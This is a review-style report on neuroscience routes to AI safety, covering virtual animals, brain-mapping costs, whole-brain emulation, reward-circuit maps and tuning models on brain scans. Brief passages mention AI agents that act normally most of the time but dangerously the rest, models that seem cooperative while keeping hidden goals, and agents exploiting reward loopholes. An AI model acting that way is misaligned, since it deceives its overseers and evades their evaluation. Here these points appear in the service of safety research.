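The state can include neural activity, chemical signals, limb positions, the load on each muscle, and the wiring that stores the animal's memories. Some researchers would give the model measurements from several past moments instead of one, because the series can partly make up for unmeasured variables.

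Even an excellent model might fail this test. Mineault and colleagues consider brains and behaviour to be close to chaotic, which means that tiny differences can grow until they dominate. In a chaotic system, a small starting error $\delta_0$ grows roughly exponentially at some rate $\lambda$, so the prediction stays within tolerance only until

$$t^* \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\epsilon}{\delta_0}$$

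If the error doubled every tenth of a second and began at a thousandth of the tolerance, the prediction would fail after about one second. Measuring the fly a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only one more second. Errors in the virtual surroundings, such as slightly wrong friction under a foot, have the same effect.

Weather forecasters face the same problem, but climate scientists can still predict what a typical January will be like. A virtual animal could likewise match a real one closely for a short time and statistically over longer periods. One way to compare long-run behaviour is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the virtual animal's distribution of behaviour, $Q$, is from the real animal's, $P$:

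$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

If a real fly walks 60% of the time, grooms 30% and rests 10%, a virtual fly with the same proportions scores a perfect 0, even if it grooms at different moments. A virtual fly that walks 90% of the time, grooms 5% and rests 5% scores 0.36. Mineault and colleagues propose comparing neural activity in a similar way.

Such scores can miss rare behavior that matters for safety. If the virtual fly spent 1% of its time doing something no real fly ever does, and divided the rest among normal behaviors in the right proportions, it would score 0.01, which is almost perfect. Safety researchers want to detect AI agents that behave normally 99% of the time and dangerously the rest.

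The embodied Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the virtual animal from a living one, handles this somewhat better because a judge may notice a single bizarre act. It also places the virtual animal in environments it was not trained on. But people are not experts on fly behaviour, and the test is slow. Mineault and colleagues suggest training automated judges on the reactions of people or of the animal's own species, but warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimises for it. They would also test whether the virtual animal learns as the real one does, including whether it fails at the same things.

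### Why a body and a brain might make an agent safer

In their safety argument, Mineault and colleagues assume that only a small proportion of all possible agents that behave intelligently would be compatible with people. Each extra requirement on an agent rules out some candidates, and they hope a larger share of the rest are safe. Training on behaviour alone leaves many candidates. Matching brain activity and controlling a body should leave fewer, and so might matching a connectome or responding correctly when researchers stimulate particular neurons. The resulting agent would only need to be safer than the AI that developers would otherwise build.

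Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of embodied twins for AI safety depends on assumptions that are difficult to evaluate, and that the premise needs careful examination. They cite evidence that models generalise better when researchers give them more varied data or require them to be consistent with a connectome. This supports the claim about robustness, but it doesn't show that the resulting agents would have goals that suit people.

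The constraints also favor models that resemble the recorded animal, which may not be one that people can live with safely. A perfect virtual fly would be robust in the ways flies are, but it would not take human interests into account. The argument is strongest for a digital twin of a person, but the data for building one are the poorest. Mineault and colleagues recommend finding the simplest species whose twin would still be useful for learning how to align AI with people, and recording groups of animals as they interact.

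Further training in the virtual world could also weaken the constraints. Each time researchers reward the agent for finishing a task, its behaviour may shift from the animal's towards whatever earns the reward. Researchers could measure this shift and test the main premise at the same time. They would build two virtual rats with the same body, train both on the same filmed behaviour, and train only one on neural recordings as well. If the two behaved equally well in unfamiliar and risky situations, the recordings would have added nothing to safety.

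The leader of a 175-page report on brain emulation writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he initially hoped AI models given thought and behaviour from human brains would act more in line with human values. He is now less certain of this because AI is developing so quickly, and puts more weight on benefits to science and medicine.

### How fast recording is growing

Both kinds of twin need far more data than researchers have. Public archives hold about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals, where one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for an hour. Ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, account for more than 94% of the neuron-hours in DANDI, one of the main archives.

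The neuroscientist Ian Stevenson first measured the growth in electrode recording and found that the number of neurons recorded at once doubled about every seven years. He later revised this to six years. Mineault and colleagues extended his list of studies, using a language model to find relevant papers, and fitted a trend to recordings made since 1990.

| Method | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate | Projection for 2035 |
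|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 5.2 years | About 4 times | Recordings of 10,000 neurons are commonplace |
| Calcium imaging | 1.6 years | About 76 times | Recordings reach 10 million neurons |

Recording 10,000 neurons continuously for 330 hours, or about two weeks, would match the 3.3 million neuron-hours in today's archives. The trend in neuron counts doesn't reflect signal quality, which varies widely in imaging. Mineault and colleagues expect that as imaging approaches whole-brain coverage, improvements will come more from cleaner signals than from additional neurons.

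Accuracy grows much more slowly than the recordings do. In several recent models of neural activity, and in the middle range of the curves for sensory twins, accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data $N$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha \log_2 N + \beta$$

Each doubling of the data adds the same amount, $\alpha$, to the score. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons raises the score by three points, the next three points take another 2,000 neurons, and the three after that take another 4,000. Because recordings grow exponentially, the score rises linearly over time. At current rates, ten years of progress would add about $1.9\alpha$ with electrodes and $6.3\alpha$ with imaging, if other things stayed equal. A funder who wants faster improvement has to pay for exponentially more data.

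### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Neither trend helps much with human brains, since both methods are too invasive for healthy volunteers. The largest new attempt to avoid this limitation is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train a foundation model on it. This would provide about 140 hours per person, compared with about an hour and a half for Meta's TRIBE v2.

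The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten experimental campaigns, each adding another domain of mental function to a single model. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced, using two kinds of scanner one after the other. A 7-tesla MRI machine, which has a much stronger magnet than ordinary hospital scanners, locates brain activity to within about a millimetre. A wearable helmet with optically pumped magnetometers (OPM-MEG) records the timing of that activity. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) quotes a researcher on the project who says that using only one scanner would lose important information.

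The institute's boldest hypothesis is that a model forced to match volunteers' fMRI and MEG signals, as well as their behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner does. The institute hopes this detail will rival that of implanted electrodes. This might work if few patterns of brain activity could produce both signals. But very different models can fit the same fMRI data, and adding MEG may not be enough to choose between them. Researchers could test the hypothesis on epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains, by comparing the model's fine detail with the electrode recordings.

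Stanford has declined to disclose the budget. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are the main donors, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai has also given money. The Transmitter reported at the launch that questions remained about the project's scientific utility and feasibility. Nine days later, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit volunteers, according to Chan.

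Some researchers would also dispute the name "digital twin". Ruohan Zhang, quoted in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, says that a digital twin brain represents a specific individual and stays connected to the living brain through data. By that standard, a model built from the pooled data of 100 people would not qualify unless the team fitted it to each person and kept it up to date. The Stanford model also has no simulated body, so it would be only part of an embodied twin.

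The project's stated goals are to advance neuroscience and improve the treatment of brain disorders, and they do not include AI safety. Daniel Yamins, one of its leaders, wants to predict where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased to a healthy state. Safety researchers could still benefit, because the institute has promised to share its data and models with researchers worldwide. They would gain most if later recording campaigns covered cooperation or responses to adversarial images.

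### Other large projects

MICrONS, a collaboration of more than 150 scientists, recorded neural activity in a piece of mouse cortex the size of a grain of sand and mapped the wiring of the same piece. It published its main results in 2025. Its name, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, reflects an original interest in better AI, not in AI safety. A project scientist quoted in Lab Manager expects researchers to use the map to compare healthy brains with models of disease.

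Meta wants TRIBE v2 to help build better AI systems, which could include safer ones, but safety isn't a stated aim. The accompanying paper, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), reports predictions several times more accurate than those of older linear models and presents the result as a way to unify cognitive neuroscience.

Large brain projects have a mixed record. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) compares two that were under way in 2014. The Allen Institute in Seattle set out to catalogue the brain's cell types, connections and responses, and released the datasets it had promised. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort costing about a billion euros, focused mainly on simulating brains. Its leader, Henry Markram, lost his position in 2015 after neuroscientists protested against the project's management.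 Mineault attributes the project's problems to overpromising, an unwieldy consortium of more than 100 institutions, and a plan to simulate cellular details that nobody could yet measure.

Mineault concludes that a detailed plan with a budget and an organisation behind it can generally reach its goals. Stanford's project resembles the Allen Institute's in collecting its own data, but without a published budget outsiders can't judge whether the money matches the plan. Mineault also thinks neuroscientists are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially, which is a reason to treat his own team's projections for 2035 with caution.

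## Brain wiring maps and whole-brain emulation

The roadmap's third proposal is a biophysically detailed model, which would rebuild a brain from its wiring and the properties of its cells. A model that covered a whole brain and reproduced its function would be the kind of emulation Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2008.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulating a human brain. In 2024, according to Asimov Press, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain contains, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. But nobody has a wiring map of a human brain, so the team extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's head. They also gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of synapses.

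### How researchers map wiring

Mapping a synapse means resolving features 20 to 30 nanometres across, and an ordinary light microscope can't separate anything closer than about 200. Most wiring maps therefore come from electron microscopes. The work has five steps:

1. Slice: researchers harden the tissue and shave it into slices less than 100 nanometres thick.
2. Image: they photograph each slice.
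3. Align: software stacks the photographs into a three-dimensional volume.
4. Trace: a neural network follows each cell from slice to slice and marks out its shape.
5. Proofread: people check the traced cells and correct the network's mistakes.

The MICrONS project cut a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex into 28,000 slices and charted 200,000 cells and 523 million connections (The New York Times, 2025). Because the team had already recorded neural activity in the same tissue, researchers can compare what a neuron responds to with what it connects to.

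The map still needs a lot of correction. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MICrONS team made more than a million manual edits to release about 1,500 proofread cells, or roughly 700 edits per cell. The team also had to reconstruct the block in separate pieces because some slices were lost. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the block.

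### Why proofreading dominates the cost

Tracing software makes mistakes by splitting one neuron into several pieces or merging two neurons into one. A wrong merge does more damage to a wiring map because it assigns each neuron the other's connections. Human proofreaders find both kinds of mistake by scrolling through the images.

Proofreading the fruit fly map was manageable. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* describes a consortium of 287 researchers who, with help from volunteers, spent an estimated 33 person-years on it. One fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread. A mouse neuron is much larger and has more branches, and can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million working years.

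In 2023 the research charity Wellcome published the most detailed plan for mapping the wiring of a mouse brain. Its own summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, estimates about 100,000 person-years of proofreading, or three hours per neuron, which assumes that proofreading will become much faster. But Mineault and colleagues, citing the same report, give 300,000 to a million person-years. According to Asimov Press, Wellcome expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading to cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project to take up to 17 years.

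Andrew Payne, who heads the brain-mapping non-profit E11 Bio, breaks down Wellcome's figures in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) and adds about $800 million for aligning and tracing. He puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total. That fits the upper end of Wellcome's range, while at the lower end the share is about 86%. In either case, cheaper microscopes would hardly change the price of a mouse map unless researchers also found a way to avoid most of the proofreading.

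### Barcodes and light microscopes

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one something like its own colour. In the grey images from an electron microscope, neighbouring fibres look alike. Payne compares tracing them to following the lines on a black-and-white underground map, where it is hard to see which line is which after a crossing.

The researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of harmless viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 proteins. Every infected neuron takes up a random selection of the viruses and fills with the corresponding proteins, and this combination is the neuron's barcode. Eighteen proteins allow $2^{18} - 1 = 262{,}143$ combinations of one or more.

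To read the barcodes, the researchers embed slices of the brain in a gel that absorbs water and swells, stretching the tissue to five times its original size. This makes details visible that were too small for a light microscope. They stain the tissue with fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins, photograph it and wash the antibodies out. They do this seven times, using different antibodies each time. Software uses the barcodes to mark the boundaries between neurons and to rejoin pieces of a neuron that the tracing had split, even across a gap where a slice is missing.

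In the pilot study described in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), 80% of the cell bodies had a barcode that was unique within the sample. Software traced neurons eight times further before making an error than with a single colour. The team also stained synaptic proteins and located about 9 million synapses, which electron microscopes can't label by molecule.

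This is good evidence that barcodes help, but the test was small. The pilot covered 10 million cubic micrometres of the hippocampus, about one 50,000th of a mouse brain, and the results come from a preprint that has not passed peer review. The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that the viruses labelled, and it is a gain over single-colour light microscopy, not electron microscopy. If the same improvement applied to the MICrONS map, edits per neuron would fall from 700 to about 90, but a whole mouse brain would still need some 6 billion edits.

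Larger volumes also need more barcodes. Suppose each of $b$ proteins appears independently in a fraction $p$ of neurons. The probability that two neurons have the same barcode is

$$\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right]^b$$

In the pilot, each protein appeared in about 20% of cells, so with 18 proteins, two randomly chosen neurons have about a one in a thousand chance of carrying the same combination. The chance would be much lower if all 262,143 possible combinations were equally common, but most neurons carry only a few of the proteins. On the same assumptions, about 60 proteins would give 99% of a mouse's neurons a unique barcode. Fewer might be enough in practice, because the software only has to distinguish neurons that are near each other.

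Payne forecast in December 2024 that a map of the whole mouse brain could be possible within five years if E11 Bio increased both the number of barcodes and the imaged volume about tenfold each year. Going from the pilot's volume to a whole mouse brain would take slightly fewer than five tenfold increases. He had planned to release the preprint, the first milestone, in early 2025, but it appeared at the end of September.

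Other researchers have traced neurons in expanded tissue without barcodes. preLights' *Light microscopy based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes LICONN, a method that expands the tissue in several steps and traces the neurons densely, though with manual proofreading. E11 Bio wants to combine the two approaches, which would cover the neurons that its viruses miss.

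### What a map would cost

Estimates for a mouse differ by a factor of about a thousand. In August 2025, Adam Marblestone and Payne added their own estimate in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

| Map | Estimate | Date | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, electron microscopes | $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading, up to 17 years | 2023 | Wellcome, as Asimov Press reports it | People do the proofreading |
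| Human, electron microscopes | $20–59 trillion | 2024 | Mineault and colleagues | Wellcome's costs grow in proportion to brain volume |
| Mouse, barcodes | $7 million per map, after $10 million of equipment | 2024 | Mineault and colleagues | Barcodes eliminate proofreading as the main cost |
| Mouse, barcodes | About $30 million | August 2025 | Marblestone and Payne | The new methods work at full scale |
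| Mouse, new methods combined | $100 million, in about five years | Early 2026 | Asimov Press | Software does almost all the proofreading |
| Human, new methods combined | About $100 billion for the first map | Early 2026 | Asimov Press | A human map costs 1,000 times as much as a mouse map |

Mineault and colleagues describe their estimated cost of mapping a human brain as about two years of US economic output. The economy produced roughly $29 trillion in 2024, so that description fits only the upper end of their range. The lower end is about eight months of output. Nobody has proposed either figure as a budget, and at these costs nobody will map a human brain with the methods Wellcome costed.

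Proofreading accounts for most of the gap between the mouse estimates. Wellcome assumed that people would do it, while the $7 million estimate depends on barcodes making it cheap. The Asimov Press essay also relies partly on PATHFINDER, a program that Google Research released in 2025. It was trained on thousands of human-checked examples to recognize what real neurons look like, and it rejects implausible joins. According to the essay, it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Applied to Wellcome's range, that would bring the cost down to between $90 million and $260 million, without any barcodes. That is about what Wellcome allowed for imaging, so cheaper microscopes would then start to matter. Payne expects light microscopes to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost.

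The estimates also cover different costs. The $7 million is the price of one more map once the method works and the laboratory has its equipment, so it excludes the years of development. In his Asimov Press essay, the physician Max Schons first gives a figure of $100 million, but later estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions and subsequent maps in the tens of millions. Those later figures are probably the better guide to what a funder would have to pay.

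The $7 million estimate also depends on reducing storage costs. Payne notes that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to compress them while the microscopes run. The estimate assumes that microscopes photograph every point about 100 times to read long barcodes, which adds to the data that must be compressed.

Mineault and colleagues suggest that a human map could cost less than $1 billion within ten years. They describe a way to read 125 barcode proteins in three rounds of imaging, using microscopes with five lasers and five cameras. This is still only a design, and the pilot needed seven rounds to read 18 barcode proteins and five synaptic ones. Schons, an enthusiast writing more than a year later, puts the first human map at $100 billion, more than a hundred times as much.

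### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map shows where neurons touch but leaves out much of what a simulation needs:

- Strength. A large synapse usually has a stronger effect than a small one, so images give some indication. But the relation varies a lot, and researchers have not measured it for most types of cell.
- Neuromodulators. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can spread beyond the synapse where a neuron releases them and change how many other cells respond. In *C. elegans*, signals travel through the nervous system differently from what the wiring predicts, partly because neurons also communicate outside synapses.
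- Plasticity. A map shows synapses at one moment. Without the rules by which they change, a simulated animal could not learn anything new.

Mineault and colleagues propose measuring samples of each cell type in detail, then training software to predict a neuron's properties from its shape and molecules. PRISM could help because it lets researchers stain for receptors in the tissue they are mapping. However, the predictions would describe a typical cell of each type, and one animal's brain may differ from another's because of variation among cells of the same type.

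Scientists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a full working emulation of its roughly 300 neurons. Schons attributes this to a shortage of recordings of neural activity. The best experiments capture about half of the neurons in an immobilised worm and less than a third in a crawling one, whose head swings too fast for the software to follow. His explanation is plausible, but it also implies that the wiring map has not made up for the missing recordings.

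### What fly simulations have reproduced

The fruit fly offers better evidence. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a model of all 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain, using a standard simplification called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $V_i$ that drifts back to its resting level and moves when other neurons fire:

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

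Here $s_j(t)$ is the signal from neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to neuron $i$ (positive if it excites, negative if it inhibits), taken from the wiring map, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When $V_i$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

The researchers sent simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The neurons that fired matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced the circuits for feeding and grooming. As a control, the researchers also shuffled the connection strengths. *Notable Progress Has Been Made in Whole Brain Emulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the work as confirming that the fly's wiring alone largely determines what the simulation does.

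That conclusion holds for a small part of the fly's behaviour. Most of the model brain stayed silent during the feeding experiment, and the model had no body and did not fly, court or learn. Feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, with short paths from the senses to the muscles, so wiring is most likely to explain them. The traits that interest safety researchers, such as caution in an unfamiliar place, probably depend more on an animal's internal state and past experience, which the model leaves out.

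A second group built an artificial network with the connections of the fly's visual system, left the unknown properties adjustable and trained the network to perform visual tasks. After training, its units responded much as the real cells do. This suggests that researchers can infer some missing properties without measuring them, at least where they know what task the circuit performs. The task of a circuit for trust is harder to specify.

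Researchers also haven't settled how much detail a simulation needs. One model of mouse visual cortex has 230,000 neurons, of which about 50,000 have detailed shapes and ion channels. A simplified version that treats every neuron as a single point gave results consistent with the detailed one. If this holds more widely, emulation would need far less computing, since simulating one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons takes about 500 hours on one processor core.

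### The 2025 emulation report

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) assesses twenty years of progress in recording, mapping and simulating brains. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

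The report's central finding is that mapping is advancing faster than recording. By its figures, the cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and could approach $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion. Recording has no comparable path to whole-brain scale. Researchers can now film about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion, 700 times as many.

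The group therefore recommends starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, where researchers can both record and map most of the brain. They could then remove one kind of detail at a time from a simulation and test whether it still behaves correctly. The first such dataset is nearly complete. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Producing the dataset took hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million.

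Schons thinks a convincing emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. He estimates that a mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s. These are his optimistic figures. He allows that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

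These sources are less independent than they look. Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov wrote both the emulation report and the 2024 roadmap, and Marblestone and Payne contributed to the report. Philip Shiu, another of the report's authors, built the Berkeley fly model. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes agreement among the documents weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

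### Would an emulated mind be safe?

Mineault and colleagues argue that emulation could help with AI safety because an emulated human mind might fail in ways that people recognise, and people could apply their existing moral rules to it.

Schons argues that imitation is not enough. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, he says that emulation means "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior in the first place". A language model reproduces human writing through a different mechanism. A system that behaved like a kind person for the same reasons as a kind person should keep doing so in untested situations, which offers more assurance than a model that has only learned to sound kind.

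But the argument depends on emulating a specific, kind person, and early emulations probably won't do that. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, without any individual's memories or personality. It would have no personal history by which to judge its character, and it would still have ordinary human faults.

Small errors could make an emulation worse than a typical person. Marblestone and Payne argue that in schizophrenia, depression and some other disorders, the brain's gross anatomy is intact but its long-range wiring is subtly different. They offer this as a medical reason to map brains. It is also a reason to distrust an emulation, since a map with subtle errors might produce a disturbed mind, and its builders might not know which errors mattered.

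To find out whether an emulation was safe, researchers would have to expose it repeatedly to threats and temptations. If it could suffer, much of that testing would be morally wrong. Schons does not cover the ethics of emulation in his essay.

The other objection is timing. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a memo on LessWrong, considers when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and whether it would then make a difference. On Schons's optimistic schedule, human emulation is about twenty years away. He doubts that AI will shorten this by much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue and are limited by chemistry. The pace of AI has also made him less certain of his original safety motive. Because he led the emulation report, his doubt counts heavily against treating emulation as a near-term safety plan.

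### Mapping the circuits behind reward

Marblestone and Payne's proposal depends much less on emulation. They want the map itself, especially of the brain circuits that generate rewards. AI developers train language models with feedback, such as people's ratings of the models' answers. Marblestone and Payne think this shapes a model's behaviour but may leave its hidden goals unchanged, as with a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative.

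Mammals also learn from rewards, but structures deep in their brains produce several reward signals at once, some of which compete. Marblestone and Payne say these signals keep impulses in check and push animals towards bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has mapped the complete reward circuitry of any mammal, and MICrONS covers only a piece of cortex, not the deep structures. Marblestone and Payne argue that a full map would give AI researchers a "reference design" for artificial motivation.

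One proposal calls for a five-year, $150 million programme to map five brains: those of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Congress would fund it through the National Science Foundation. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies with a single breeding queen. Circuits that all the animals share might be basic to mammalian motivation, and differences between their circuits might explain their different social habits.

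The schedule calls for a pilot map of ten cubic millimetres in the first year, a thousand times the volume of the PRISM pilot, and a complete mouse brain by the end of the second year. Both authors have a stake in the plan. Payne runs E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio. They identify these roles in the proposal.

Even if the work finishes on time, five brains would be a weak basis for comparison. With one animal of each species besides the mouse, researchers could not easily tell species differences from individual differences. Voles and mole-rats also differ in eyesight, diet and lifespan, as well as in their social lives. Comparing prairie voles with closely related voles that don't form pairs would isolate the social difference better. Neuroscientists have linked pair-bonding in voles to the location of receptors for the hormones oxytocin and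 vasopressin in the brain, so the molecular labels may be as important as the wiring.

The animals are also imperfect models of good behaviour. Marblestone and Payne write that reward circuits shape mammals to be "(mostly) cooperative". Naked mole-rats, for example, cooperate within their colony but attack intruders from others. An AI system with rewards modelled on theirs might be loyal to its own group and dangerous to everyone else. Researchers would have to know which part of the circuit produces which behaviour, and that requires recordings and experiments as well as a wiring map.

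Better maps could also make AI more capable. Payne's 2024 post lists blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI first among the benefits of a mouse map, with continual learning and energy efficiency as examples, and then mentions safety. Once the map is public, as Marblestone and Payne intend, anyone could use it to make AI more capable or safer.

The timing objection applies less to the proposal than to emulation, since the proposal needs a mouse-sized map and no simulation. Part of the data may arrive even without the proposal, because the Allen Institute plans to reconstruct circuits of the mouse's basal ganglia, deep structures involved in reward and choosing actions. Engineers could also test the central idea now by training one AI agent on a single reward and another on several competing rewards, then comparing how each behaves when it finds a loophole. If competing rewards made no difference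 in simple agents, the case for spending $150 million to copy the mammalian arrangement would be weaker.

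## Training AI on human brain signals

The roadmap's fifth proposal is to fine-tune AI systems on data from human brains. Developers already train language models on what people write and on which answers they prefer, but this data records only the outcomes of people's thinking. A network can learn to reproduce those outcomes through a shortcut and then fail badly on unfamiliar cases. Mineault and colleagues hope that brain activity shows how people reach decisions, and that a network trained on it will reach decisions in a similar way.

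Brain-informed process supervision is a proposal to use human brain scans in training AI models. In ordinary process supervision, developers reward a model for each correct step as well as for the final answer, much as a maths teacher gives marks for working. Good step-by-step data is tedious and expensive to collect, and brain scans might supply some of it without requiring people to explain their reasoning.

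Mineault and colleagues expect brain data to help most where other labels are hard to get. People find it difficult to label a moral choice or a complex emotion, and they often can't explain how they avoided a car accident or why a conversation felt awkward. Sometimes the hidden mental state itself matters, as when someone praises a colleague's plan but distrusts the colleague.

The simplest scheme is to match a network's internal activity to the brain's, as researchers did for vision networks with animal recordings. A more ambitious scheme would teach a language model to predict the brain activity of a person working through the same problem, then base its answer on that prediction. Mineault and colleagues suggest fMRI for early experiments because many universities have scanners. For large-scale data collection, they prefer implanted electrodes or functional ultrasound, which cost less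 per additional hour but generally require surgery or are still experimental in people. EEG is cheap and safe, and most recent experiments on live feedback use it.

### Vision models tuned on similarity judgments

Researchers can also learn about how people think from behavioural tests, without recording brain activity. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used a test in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. The choices show how people group things. Most people would put a dog and a fish together and leave out a chair, but an image network may group a lizard with plants because they have similar colours and textures.

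The team first adjusted the features of a large vision network to predict people's choices. This "teacher" matched people's choices on 61.7% of test questions. Guessing would score 33%, and the highest possible score is about 67% because people disagree. The team then used the teacher to generate answers to the same kind of question about a huge number of ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned several other vision networks on those answers.

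The fine-tuned networks improved most on questions about broad categories. Before tuning they matched the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time, and afterwards 66% to 69%. They also became unsure about the same questions as people. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty as

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the weight the network gives to each of the three possible answers, so $H$ is highest when all three seem equally good. On the broad questions, the correlation between this uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

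Tuning also helped with ordinary tasks. The networks classified pictures better in 32 of 40 tests when given one labelled example of each category. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that usually fool image networks. Mineault and colleagues treat such results as support for supervising how a model represents the world. The results also raise the standard for brain data, because they came from people clicking on pictures, which costs far less than scanning their brains.

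### Speech models tuned on brain scans

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, fine-tuned three small speech models (Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's audio encoder) to predict people's fMRI recordings from the audio they heard. The recordings came from eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of podcast stories. The researchers tuned a separate copy of each model for each listener.

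They then tested the models on a story left out of the training. In brain regions that process meaning, two of the three models predicted activity about 30% better than before, and Whisper showed no significant gain. Earlier research had found that speech models predict these regions mostly from the sounds of words. Moussa and colleagues measured that dependence by removing sound features, such as pairs of neighbouring speech sounds, from the model's internal activity and calculating the percentage of predictive accuracy that disappeared:

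$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{B_o - B_r}{B_o}$$

Here $B_o$ is the accuracy before the removal and $B_r$ is the accuracy after it. If accuracy fell from 0.4 to 0.1, $R$ would be 75%. Brain-tuning reduced $R$ in the meaning regions for all three models.

Tuning on brain scans also made the models better at recognising speech, identifying words and distinguishing types of sentence. They outperformed models tuned on shuffled scans and, on most tasks, models tuned to imitate a speech model about nine times larger. This is stronger evidence than the vision experiments with animal data provide, because the brain data improved the models more than a serious artificial alternative did, while adding less than 0.7% to their original training data.

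However, the models had only about 90 million adjustable weights, so the experiment doesn't show that scans would improve a leading system. The tasks also measured how well the models understood speech. The task closest to social judgment was recognising a speaker's emotion, on which one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Moussa and colleagues had expected little improvement on this task because tone of voice reveals emotion more than the words do.

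### The null result on moral judgments

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to moral reasoning, a topic closer to safety. The fMRI data came from a 2013 experiment in which people read short scenarios about harmful, impure or neutral acts and rated how wrong each act was. In 450 training runs, the team fine-tuned four language models, with 108 million to 864 million weights, on these scans, on moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, or on both.

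Training on the scans had no consistent effect. One measure was the correlation between brain activity predicted from the model and the activity in scans left out of training. For the largest model, this correlation was 0.271 before tuning and 0.273 after tuning on both the scans and the ETHICS questions. For another model, it fell from 0.173 to 0.156. Adding the scans also didn't make the models more accurate on the ETHICS questions than training on the questions alone.

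Karpov and colleagues call for more data on moral reasoning, and Mineault and colleagues also suspect there was too little. Data is scarce even for ordinary reading. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses two of the public fMRI reading datasets with the most data per person. In one, each of eight volunteers provided 1,211 brain images, about 40 minutes of scanning. Mineault and colleagues recommend at least tens of hours per person, and ideally hundreds. The Stanford Digital Brain Project's planned 140 hours would meet that standard, but its first recordings will not focus on moral choices.

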